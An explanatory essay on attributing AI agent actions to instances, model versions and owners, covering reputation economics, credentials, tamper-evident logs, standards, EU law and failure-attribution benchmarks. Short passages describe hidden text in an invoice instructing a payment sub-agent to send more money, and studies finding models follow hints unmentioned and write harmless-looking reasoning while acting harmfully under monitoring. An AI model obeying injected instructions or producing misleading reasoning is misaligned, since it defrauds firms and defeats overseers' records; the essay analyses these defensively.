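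The researchers then let the written strategies play against each other in a million simulated sequences. With the advice, cooperation fell from 37 per cent to 7, while it held steady at 18 per cent among students who had received none. Under the recommended rule, a single student who always chose B made every later follower of the rule choose B as well. In the working paper, 20 of the 38 advised students had written some conditional rule of this type. The published version (2001) is bleaker, reporting that most subjects ignored the history even when advised to use it.

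A later study, *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018), compared replacing one member at a time with replacing both at once in two-person organisations. Where membership overlapped, newcomers responded to what had happened before they arrived, but cooperation did not rise much, and the study reports "at best weak support" for the theory. In *Public Good Provision in Blended Groups of Partners and Strangers*, Grund, Harbring and Thommes found that teams with members who moved between groups were less productive than permanent teams. The prospect of staying does seem to matter to people. In *Decisions on Extending Group Membership*, Grund reports that the decision whether to extend a temporary member's contract affected the effort of both that member and the permanent members.

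Even people who could collect the reward in cash mostly failed to use the structure the theory describes. Organisations whose members do cooperate presumably get help from contracts, supervision and habit. Dickson and Shepsle themselves think that contracts and outside enforcement describe modern labour markets better than their model does, and they intend the model for settings such as tribes and parties. An owner of AI agents should therefore not expect overlapping instances to keep one another honest merely because an orchestrator staggers their start times.

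### A name that outlives its owner

Members of the partnership watch one another, whereas customers usually see only the firm's name. David Kreps argued in 1990 that employees learn from a firm's culture what behaviour the firm expects of them, much as they would from a convention. In his model, as in Cremer's, later generations of workers can punish current ones who behave badly. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2016) note in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* that Steven Tadelis treated the firm itself as the holder of the reputation, able to sell its name.

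An owner who can sell the name of her business has a reason to protect its reputation until the day she leaves. A baker who retires in a year won't see most of her customers after that, so by the logic of the repeated game she might as well use cheaper flour. But if she plans to sell the bakery with its name, a year of bad bread will lower the price. The buyer pays for the name because customers will go on trusting it. That trust also lets a careless buyer profit for a while from the baker's good record, especially if customers don't notice that the bakery has changed hands.

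This mechanism carries over to AI agents better than the others because it does not require the worker to last. The owner of the invoicing agent has a name to protect and could sell the business along with it. But unlike the baker, who does her own baking, the owner has to get good work out of instances that own no part of the name. Large firms have the same difficulty with their staff. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) complains that economists had treated the firm as a black box and ignored why individual workers would defend its reputation. Car buyers cannot punish the engineer who built their car, because they do not know the engineer's name. Tirole's answer is that the firm can, by dismissing employees when it has evidence of poor work.

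The threat of dismissal has little effect on an AI instance that will end within hours anyway, so an owner who wants to protect the firm's name must rely on choosing the model, setting its instructions and permissions, and checking its work before it reaches the customer.

### Inheriting a bad name

Tirole mainly asks why a group's reputation affects how others treat its members, and why it can outlast the people who earned it. His answer assumes that clients know only part of what each member has done, so a clean record is some evidence of honesty but not proof. If clients knew everything, they would have no use for the group's reputation, and if they knew nothing about individuals, no member would gain by behaving well.

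Suppose a town has 100 contractors. Thirty are always honest, 20 always cheat, and 50 are opportunists who cheat if it pays. Records expose only 40 per cent of those who have cheated. If the opportunists are working honestly, 92 contractors have a clean record, made up of the 80 who do not cheat and 12 undetected cheats. A client who picks one of the 92 at random has an 87 per cent chance of honest work. If the opportunists are cheating, 72 contractors have a clean record but only 30 of them are honest, so the chance is 42 per cent.

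A client who wants to be at least 60 per cent sure before handing over a large job will trust a clean record in the first town but not in the second. An opportunist in the second town therefore gains nothing from a clean record, so he keeps cheating, and the clients are right to distrust him. Tirole shows that, under suitable conditions, either situation can persist with exactly the same kinds of people.

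Tirole then asks what happens if a well-behaved society has one bad period, in which the gains from corruption are so large that everyone cheats. Their bad records leave them with less to gain from honesty afterwards, so they keep cheating. A newcomer who arrives in the next period has done nothing wrong, but clients can't tell how long he has been in business, so he looks like anyone else whose misconduct has not been discovered. If that suspicion is likely to last long enough, he does better by cheating from the start. The number of cheats then does not fall, and the next period's newcomers are in the same position. In this model, a crackdown that lasts a single period has no effect afterwards. Tirole calls this an example and has no general proof that corruption spreads more easily than it recedes.

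A firm can get stuck with a bad reputation in the same way after a period of lax management. If it replaces only workers who quit and those it can prove did bad work, it may never regain its good reputation, and its only chance may be to dismiss everybody, including the honest workers.

Tirole's model does not fit copies of one configured agent well. In the model, clients use a group's past to guess which type of person they are facing, but ten instances with the same weights and instructions are not a mixture of honest and dishonest workers. They differ in their context and in chance variation between runs. If one instance rounds an invoice wrongly, a client can reasonably suspect the next one because it is the same program, whereas Tirole's newcomer suffers for what other people did. Tirole's firm gains by firing a dishonest worker because it draws the replacement from a mixed pool, but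 an owner who starts another instance gets the same worker again. Dismissing everyone is drastic for a human firm but fairly easy for the agent's owner, who can move it to a different model version overnight, though it is harder to convince customers that the change is real.

Tirole's model fits owners better. Owners differ in how careful they are, some would cut corners if it were profitable, and they last long enough to gain or lose from how they behave. Customers who cannot distinguish one firm's agent from another's will judge both by what they have heard about AI agents generally. A careful firm that deploys its first agent after a run of bad news about other firms' agents is therefore much like the newcomer in Tirole's model. Its care brings it little benefit at first, so it has less reason to take care. Nobody has measured this effect, but it follows if customers are as badly informed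 as the clients in the model.

### When a shared name helps

Groups can sustain trust by monitoring and punishing their own members. *Sustaining Group Reputation* describes an experiment in which people played a trust game with randomly changing partners and knew only which group each partner belonged to. When groups shared information about their members' transactions, good behaviour led to larger gains from exchange later on, and bad behaviour to smaller ones. When members could punish others in their own group, the threat alone was enough to discourage bad behaviour. Firms that deploy agents could copy this, for example through an association that expels careless members. Instances of an agent could not do the same among themselves, because although one can report or stop another, the stopped instance loses nothing it would otherwise have kept.

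A shared name can raise quality above what separate names would produce. In the model of Neeman and colleagues, two firms sell under one brand, and customers see only the brand's recent results. Each firm is tempted to let the other invest. But a firm with its own name can also lose its incentive to invest, and a shared brand sometimes prevents this.

Sharing a brand can give firms more reason to invest in quality than they would have alone. In some trades, a bad product reveals that its maker is incompetent, and a lone firm may give up after one visible failure because customers have already written it off. If the firm shares a brand that started with a low reputation, the failure does less damage, since the other firm may still be competent, and a success raises customers' opinion considerably, so the firm has a reason to keep investing. In other trades, a good product proves that its maker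 has rare know-how, and a lone firm can relax for a while because one more success will restore its reputation. A member of a brand that started with a high reputation is less inclined to relax, because customers still suspect that the other firm lacks the know-how, which makes the reputation harder to restore. Both results require that the firms not care too much about the future, because a patient firm has more to gain from free-riding on later efforts.

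*The Incentive Properties of Collective Reputation* finds that shared reputations can produce higher quality and welfare than individual ones. In the paper's model, however, groups without payments between members break up even when staying together would be efficient.

A developer's brand is a shared name of this sort when hundreds of firms deploy agents under it. A badly configured agent at one firm harms the brand less than it would harm the name of a small firm trading alone, so each firm is tempted to rely on the others to be careful. For the brand to encourage good work, the developer probably needs the power to charge or exclude firms that misuse it. These incentives don't apply to an AI instance, because it neither pays for the name nor earns anything from it.

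## How can an action be tied to an instance, a model version and an owner?

Owners can correct an agent's work, and customers can complain about it, only if someone can establish where the work came from. Nobody can question an instance that has ended, so attribution depends on what people and other programs recorded while it ran. Those records often belong to several companies, each of which sees only part of what happened.

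### One payment, from the request to the bank

Suppose Maria, an accounts clerk at a furniture maker, asks the firm's purchasing agent to pay three invoices totalling less than €5,000. The orchestrator starts a sub-agent (another instance, working on part of the job) for each invoice. The second sub-agent opens an invoice for €1,840, reads the amount and the account number, and calls a payment tool, a program that sends payment orders to the bank. The bank transfers the money. A week later the supplier writes that it has received nothing.

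To reconstruct the payment, an investigator needs roughly the same nine facts at every link in the chain.

| Field | Orchestrator | Second sub-agent | Payment tool | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The firm, through Maria's login | The firm | The firm | The firm, as account holder |
| Authority granted | Pay three named invoices, €5,000 at most, today | Pay one invoice, €1,840 at most, within ten minutes | Send one payment order | Accept orders under the firm's mandate |
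| Instance identifier | O-51 | S-53 | Call T-9 | The bank's own reference |
| Parent | Maria's request, R-17 | O-51 | S-53 | T-9, if the tool passes it on |
| Model version | The exact version | The exact version, which may differ | None, but the program has a version | None |
| Instructions | The firm's standing instructions and Maria's request | What the orchestrator wrote | None | None |
| Inputs | The list of invoices | The invoice file | Account number and amount | The payment order |
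| Output | Three assignments, then a summary | A call to the payment tool | A confirmation | The transfer |
| Time | 10:02:00 | 10:02:04 | 10:02:31 | 10:02:33 |

The parent field links these separate logs. Without it, the firm could only guess from the times which of the three sub-agents handled the missing payment. The inputs matter because the account number came from the invoice. If the file shows the supplier's real account, the sub-agent misread it. If it shows a different one, somebody probably altered the invoice. Finding fault from a trace is harder than this example suggests, but the firm can't begin without the file as the sub-agent received it.

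Each instance needs its own entry for the model version, because an orchestrator may run on a large model and give routine work to a cheaper one. The developer may also silently change a model while keeping its name, so an exact version number is more useful than a product name.

The owner field can go out of date because, as SC Media's columnist points out, agents can keep running long after the employee who created them has left. An entry should therefore name the firm and a post that somebody always fills, such as the head of purchasing. The columnist also recommends that firms record when an agent ended and which other agents it started. The end time helps rule out instances, since one that stopped at 10:03 cannot have sent a payment at 10:05.

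The bank may only need to know that the order came from the furniture maker, which is the thin identity discussed earlier. The furniture maker needs to know more, because it has to decide whether to change the sub-agent's instructions, the model or its own handling of invoices.

### Agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that each instance, such as a single chat session with a model, should carry an identifier that others can use to look up information about it. Chan and colleagues compare this with aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other planes of the same type. An instance's identifier could likewise lead a user to the system's safety certificates and an investigator to the people worth questioning after an incident. It could also provide a contact who can shut down a malfunctioning system. They think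 identifiers are most warranted where AI systems can have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

Any program can copy a bare identifier, such as the build number in the home-network story. To make impersonation harder, the owner's systems can issue each running program a cryptographic key for signing its requests. SPIFFE, a framework for doing this in company data centres, identifies each workload, meaning one running process or container. An issuing service checks properties of the process and then gives it a short-lived certificate, so thousands of copies of one configured agent can each get a certificate without anyone enrolling them individually. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines for use with agents and rated only the SPIFFE family ready for production.

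A certificate for a process may not identify a single instance, because one process may serve many conversations at once. OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act in a person's account on another without the password, has a similar problem. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that people working on OAuth have not always been precise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to a particular instance of it. She asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that contacts it. How much needs to be known depends on who is asking. A hotel's booking system may need to know only that somebody has authorised the booking, while a traveller whose sub-agent booked the wrong week will want to know which sub-agent it was.

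### Credentials that expire with the task

An identifier shows which program is making a request, but not whether the program is allowed what it asks for. OAuth grants permission by issuing an access token, a small file that states what its holder may do and when the permission ends. A token can also name both the person who gave the permission and the program acting for that person.

When an agent passes work to another agent, it should never pass on more authority than it has. Suppose Maria may approve payments of up to €20,000. The orchestrator's token covers three invoices, €5,000 in total, and expires at the end of the day. The second sub-agent's token covers one invoice for €1,840 and expires after ten minutes. If hidden text in the invoice file instructs the sub-agent to send €9,000, the payment tool refuses because the token does not allow it. A stolen copy of the token is useless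 once the token expires.

Expiry also helps with attribution, because a payment made under this token must have come from whoever held it during those ten minutes. But the firm has to keep its record of issuing the token long after the token expires. If it deletes both at once, the bank's copy will refer to a permission that nobody can trace to an instance.

Otsuka and colleagues say that OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well but has no standard way to show a chain of them. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, says that when systems do pass authority through several steps, often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later step from having more authority than an earlier one. As an outsider, the bank can check that the furniture maker issued the sub-agent's token, but it cannot tell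 from the token whether the firm narrowed Maria's authority along the way or accidentally widened it.

### What shared accounts hide

Many firms skip all this and let their agents use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the three sub-agents and a nightly payroll script share an account called "finance-bot", and the bank's log shows a payment by finance-bot at 10:02:33. The time rules out the payroll script, but the sub-agents ran in parallel and called the payment tool within seconds of each other, so the firm may never find out which of them sent the payment.

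Letting the agent use Maria's own login is worse, because the log then shows that Maria made the payment, and she may find it hard to prove that she didn't. An employee who pays a friend's false invoice can also blame the agent, and nothing in the log will disprove his claim.

More than two-thirds of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance study said they could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents, according to SC Media's column. The alliance is an industry association, and some of its members sell security products and gain if the figure alarms their customers. The figure also reflects how confident respondents feel, since nobody tested their logs. But it is plausible given how many organisations run agents on shared keys. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human accounts and credentials in companies, which found 144 for every human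 one. That count covers ordinary scripts as well as AI agents, so many firms already had large numbers of poorly labelled programs before agents arrived.

### Logs that show tampering

Even if the furniture maker gave every instance its own credential and kept all nine fields, the supplier could object in a lawsuit that the firm might have edited its own log. A common answer is to chain the entries with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. Each entry stores the hash of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

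In a toy version of this, each entry is a single number, whereas real systems hash the entry's whole text. An entry's hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the entry's number, is divided by 997. The first entry is 5,000. It has nothing before it, so its previous hash is 0, and 5,000 divided by 997 leaves 15. The second entry is 1,840, so the sum is 31 × 15 + 1,840 = 2,305, which leaves 311.

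| Entry | What it records | Number | Hash of the entry before | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator may spend €5,000 | 5000 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | Second sub-agent may spend €1,840 | 1840 | 15 | 311 |
| 3 | Payment sent to account ending 4417 | 4417 | 311 | 100 |
| 4 | Orchestrator reports three invoices paid | 3 | 100 | 112 |

Suppose an employee changes the account in entry 3 from 4417 to 4471. The entry's hash becomes 154, but entry 4 still stores 100, and anyone who repeats the sums will notice. To hide the change he has to recalculate entry 4, and the log then ends in 789 instead of 112. The altered log is consistent, so nobody could detect the change from the log alone. The firm's auditor could detect it if the firm had sent her the number 112 on the day. With that number she could also detect the deletion of the last two entries, which would leave a shorter but valid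 chain.

The toy rule is easy to cheat because it has only 997 possible results. An account ending in 5414, for instance, gives the same hash as one ending in 4417. Real hash functions have so many possible results that nobody can in practice find a second text with the same hash.

Chaining protects an entry only after it is written. If the payment tool never logged its call, or logged the wrong account number, every hash would still match. The software around the model should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it, so that the record of what an instance did does not depend on the instance's own report.

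### Standards for records that cross organisations

Inside one firm, all of this is a matter of engineering and discipline, but it becomes harder when an agent deals with other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on rules for a shared platform, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. At each step, more of the necessary controls are out of the deploying firm's reach. The furniture maker can make its own sub-agents keep records, and its contract with the bank can require some. But if a new supplier sends its own agent to negotiate a price, the furniture maker has to accept whatever identification that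 agent offers.

Common standards would help, but the existing ones are uneven. Otsuka and colleagues found that none of them covers an agent's whole life from enrolment to retirement. Standards for checking who is making a request are the most mature, while those for delegation across several steps are among the least. SAML, which many companies use so that staff can log in once for everything, does not work for agents because it was designed for a person at a browser. Vendors sell products that fill some of the gaps, but these use incompatible credential formats, so one firm's software may be unable to verify another firm's proof of identity.

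The IETF has begun to discuss the missing audit trail. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft first circulated in the spring, proposes a shared set of artefacts: audit records with their context, records of interactions between agents, references to evidence about the software that was running, and transparency receipts. A transparency receipt is a signed confirmation from a separately run log that it has registered an entry, and it serves the same purpose as the auditor's copy of the number 112. These artefacts are meant to let an investigator rebuild the whole chain from the user's intent to the final action, even when delegation changes along the way. A later version of the draft lists financial transactions by agents among its motivating uses.

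In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF to hold a session called *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF declined in July but held a session under that name at its November meeting in San Francisco. In these "birds of a feather" sessions, participants discuss a problem and whether the IETF should take it on. Kühlewind and a colleague had already circulated a draft charter for a working group, and had told the OAuth group that the new work would probably depend on OAuth's work on authorisation and delegation, which is still unfinished. Even if the session was received well, that would only start the process of writing a standard.

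Better records also expose the people behind the agents. Flanagan, writing after the November meeting, imagines someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits her medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Her browsing would show a travel website only which pages she opened, but her agent's instructions contain her medical condition, her budget and the interview she is hiding. If every service receives the same identifier and enough of the instructions to show that the agent acted properly, the services could combine what they know about her. The nine fields that help Maria's firm would be intrusive if it had to give all of them to the supplier.

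### Owners who stay anonymous until a dispute

A Chinese design tries to avoid this by separating the link to an owner from the disclosure of the owner's name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity system in which every registered agent has a verified owner, but the businesses it deals with cannot see who that is. He, Shan and colleagues work for organisations that include Red Date Technology, the State Information Center and the agency that manages China's internet domain names. They wrote the paper before the system's public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so it gives no results from use.

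The owner proves his identity once, for all his agents, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. He then registers each agent's public key with a service run by a company majority-owned by the State Information Center. The ministry holds the owner's identity but not the link to the agent, which the State Information Center stores under a pseudonym made for this purpose rather than under the owner's identity. When the agent uses an online service that requires accountability, it signs the call with its key, and the service learns only which agent is calling.

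If the agent then defrauds someone, the victim has a signed record that ties the action to the agent. A legal authority can find the owner by compelling both agencies to produce their halves. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding, and they acknowledge that no mathematics stops the two agencies from combining their halves, so a state that can compel both can identify anyone. The separation at least leaves a procedural record in two places, but how much that protects a dissident depends on the courts.

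The system's designers must also choose how often an agent has to sign. Signing each call makes more actions traceable than signing once per session, and cancelling an agent's credential then takes effect at its next call. However, it also lets any one service link all the agent's calls over time, although the service does not know whose agent it is. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection inherit its link to the owner without registering separately, so their actions can be traced to the owner but not to a particular sub-agent.

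He and colleagues argue that when an agent causes legal harm, the victim has a remedy only if the harm is attributed to a definite legal person. Closely watching an anonymous agent doesn't identify anyone to sue, and damaging its reputation doesn't compensate the victim. This argument is persuasive, but they concede that the person identified may not be the one responsible, because a fraudster can register agents under the name of someone paid to act as a front.

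### Code that an AI wrote and a person signed

Open-source software has had a simple system of attribution for years. Each patch submitted to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which a person certifies, among other things, that they have the right to submit the code. In 2026 the project also required contributors to name any AI that had helped them, but it dropped that requirement within the year.

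The original rule, in the documentation for kernel 7.0, asked for an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. On 1 July Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed replacing both with "LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and provided little useful information. A developer replying to an earlier draft on the mailing list defended the longer form, saying it would let developers find the patches made with a particular model if a court ruled against that model on copyright or if it turned out to favour a certain kind of security flaw. The developer declined to guess whether either use would ever matter.

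The shorter line went into the documentation, but compliance was poor. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN of 18,533 changes submitted for kernel 7.3, of which 1,884, about 10 per cent, carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors now use language models. Some people never read the rule, and others did not disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, had already noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. On 8 October a summit of about 30 senior developers agreed to abandon the requirement.

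A missing tag had become almost no evidence that a change was made without AI. If even half of the changes involved AI, 10 out of every 100 would have a tag and 40 would be AI-assisted without one, so an untagged change would have a 44 per cent chance of being AI-assisted. The argument about copyright and security flaws is also much weaker, because a search for one model's patches would have missed most of them.

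The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer has a section on attribution, but it still forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line. The human who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, add their own line and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds a bug must leave its report to a person and never send anything itself. The page also advises writing the fix in the same session that found the bug, while the model's reasoning is still in its context, much of which is lost when the instance ends.

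Contributors still have some duty to disclose their use of tools. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* applies whenever a tool, rather than a person who signed the patch, created a meaningful amount of the contribution. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that the proposal to drop the tag left these guidelines unchanged. Summit participants suggested that contributors explain how they made a patch in the cover letter, the email that introduces it. This helps the reviewer but is less useful to an investigator years later, because cover letters do not normally become part of the code's permanent history.

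The kernel developers thus gave up on recording the model version but kept recording the responsible human. This works for them because a known person submits the AI's work, and the project can refuse that person's next patch. Their decision also shows that little can be expected from records that depend on voluntary disclosure by people who may have reasons to stay silent. A log that the software writes automatically avoids that problem, although the owner can still switch it off.

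### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to log events automatically. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI, a legal category that includes systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use.
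- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs that are under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- Article 26 puts the same six-month minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for logs under its control.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect days earlier postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

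Maria's purchasing agent would probably fall outside them even then, since paying a supplier's invoice is not one of the listed uses. For an agent that does qualify, Article 12 states the log's purpose but doesn't list the fields it must contain, except for certain biometric systems. It doesn't specifically require an instance identifier or a parent instance, so a firm could comply with a log that cannot distinguish between ten instances working at once. Six months is also short, since customers often have years to bring a claim. And as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the Act classifies risks but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority.

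### What a valid record cannot show

Suppose the furniture maker did everything well. The second sub-agent had its own certificate and a token for one payment of €1,840, the payment tool checked both, and the auditor's hash matches the log. The firm then opens the stored invoice and finds that a fraudster had replaced the supplier's account number with his own. The sub-agent had permission to pay this invoice, and the money went to the fraudster.

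The records are still useful, because they clear Maria and lead to the altered file. But the bank could not have learned from the credential that this sub-agent would accept a changed account number without question. A token can limit an agent to one invoice and one amount, but it cannot easily encode Maria's intent to pay the supplier. Otsuka and colleagues call this problem semantic intent verification and list it among the gaps that no current technology closes. They add that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so an agent that handled yesterday's invoice correctly may handle today's differently.

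Records are also weaker evidence of the model version than they seem. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that a workload certificate shows which container is running but not which weights are inside it. A published profile may include a hash of the model's files, but somebody has to vouch that those files are the ones in use. An owner could register an agent, build a good reputation for it and then quietly substitute a different model.

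Ramil and colleagues propose to detect such a substitution by comparing an agent's behaviour over time with that of the model it claims to be, and they prove that this works under stated assumptions. But an honest agent's behaviour varies too, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents have no stable behavioural anchor, nothing comparable to a fingerprint. The comparison would probably reveal the substitution of a much weaker model, but it might miss a model that behaves normally on all but a few chosen invoices.

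## Can records explain a failure and show which agent was at fault?

The furniture maker's records show that the second sub-agent opened a false invoice and paid it. They don't explain why it accepted an account number the firm had never used, and nobody can ask the sub-agent because its run ended a week before the supplier complained.

As with the rounding error, the manager can only question a new instance, which reads the log without remembering the payment. Unlike a colleague reading the same file, the new instance has the sub-agent's weights, so it may react to the invoice much as the sub-agent did. But it learns from the manager's question that the payment was a mistake, and may then come up with reasons that played no part at the time.

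The nearest thing to testimony is what the sub-agent wrote while it worked. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a firm that keeps this text has an account from the time of the decision. Its value as evidence depends on whether the written reasoning actually led to the action.

### Does written reasoning show why a model acted?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the hint moves the model to C, faithful reasoning should mention it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models often followed such hints without mentioning them. A line in the invoice about new bank details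 could likewise have persuaded the sub-agent, although its written reasoning mentions only that the amount was correct.

Researchers also test written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, then checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably had little to do with the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine openly available models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, and compared this with when its written reasoning reached that answer. The two often differed, most commonly because the model had already settled and kept writing. The estimate is indirect, and the models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion weights, so the larger models that firms use as agents may behave differently.

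The mismatch arises partly because developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that this encourages reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer, but doesn't ensure that the reasoning text is a valid derivation of it.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, though the test used only one kind of hint. It also reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. An agent that reconciles forty invoices with forty orders presumably has to write down its intermediate results,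 so that part of its reasoning should be fairly good evidence of what it did. Its explanation of why it trusted an account number is weaker evidence, because it could have trusted the number without writing anything.

Asking the model about its own reasoning does not solve the problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that the reasoning in a model's record influences its outputs, but that models do not acknowledge this when asked. Even if the manager had questioned the sub-agent before its run ended, with all its reasoning still in its context, she could not have relied on its account. The paper also cites a finding that models trained while developers monitor their reasoning can write harmless-looking reasoning and still act harmfully. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning may therefore get cleaner records without changing the model's conduct.

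An investigator can use an agent's written reasoning as a lead. If the sub-agent wrote that a letter had announced new bank details, she can look for the letter in the stored inputs. If she finds it, the letter may have caused the failure, and she can test this by running the sub-agent again without it.

### Finding the decisive step

A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the agent and step responsible.

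Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the usual definition. A run is a sequence of steps, each taken by one agent, and the run as a whole either fails or succeeds. Take any step *i* of a failed run, replace it with a correct action, and let the rest of the run unfold from there. The decisive step is

i* = the smallest i for which correcting step i turns the failure into a success,

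and the agent at fault is whichever one acted at i*.

Suppose a run has eight steps. At step 2 an agent mistypes a date, which another agent corrects at step 4. At step 5 an agent reads the wrong column of a table, the next two steps calculate with the wrong number, and step 8 reports a wrong total. Correcting step 2 would not change the result, because the date was fixed at step 4 anyway. Correcting the number at step 5 or the total at step 8 would save the run. Under the definition, the fault lies at step 5 because it is the earliest step whose correction would save the run, so the agent that only passed on the bad result is not blamed.

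The Who&When benchmark (2025) made this a standard test. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents, on tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. Of these, 126 come from teams that software assembled automatically and 58 from Magentic-One, a team that people designed by hand. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The benchmark then compared three ways of using a language model as a judge:

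- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads the log in order and decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Liao and colleagues compare these methods with random guessing and with their own method, EMFA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Liao and colleagues took some of these figures from earlier papers, so conditions may differ slightly between rows.

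| Method | Hand-designed team: agent | Hand-designed team: step | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The original methods helped somewhat in finding the agent at fault but hardly at all in finding the step. On the automatic teams' logs, guessing the step at random worked better than any of the three methods.

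EMFA improves on this by following the error through the run. It starts at the step where the wrong result became visible and works out which earlier steps supplied information to that step. A language model then marks where an error entered, where it spread and where an agent corrected it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the language model judges which repair would have saved the run. EMFA doesn't test that judgment by making the repair, so its conclusion rests only on the model's reading of the log.

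### Why the scores are hard to read

Part of the difficulty was that Who&When recorded what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs with every input, the agents' settings and a working copy of the system. Their best method for reading the logs, which lets a model search the record, found the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the inputs and settings, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the method rerun parts of the system as well as read the full logs gave only slightly better results, 67 and 33 per cent. A firm that saves only its agents' answers therefore loses much of what it would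 need to locate a fault.

Other researchers wanted more reliable labels, so they created the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects one error, which yields 12,326 failed runs whose decisive step is known in advance. *AgenTracer* also injects faults, and it reruns failed runs with corrections to find where they went wrong. On AgenTracer's data, *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised model that found the agent at fault in 81 per cent of cases and the step in 63 per cent. An ordinary model reading the whole log at once scored 60 and 21 per cent. The specialised model's step score is by far the best, but it learned from failures produced by the same kind of automated process as those it was tested on. An agent that misunderstands an invoice in an office may not leave the same signs as one whose error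 was inserted by a researcher.

The position of the labels can distort scores too. In simulated customer-service runs for a retailer, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 96 per cent of the time. On two sets of airline runs, the same rule was right 67 and 88 per cent of the time. Many of these failures were omissions, such as an agent giving up without doing what the customer asked, and were labelled at the end of the run. GPT-4o, acting as judge, did worse than the rule on every set because it tended to name an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up, though an engineer might well find the early cause more useful.

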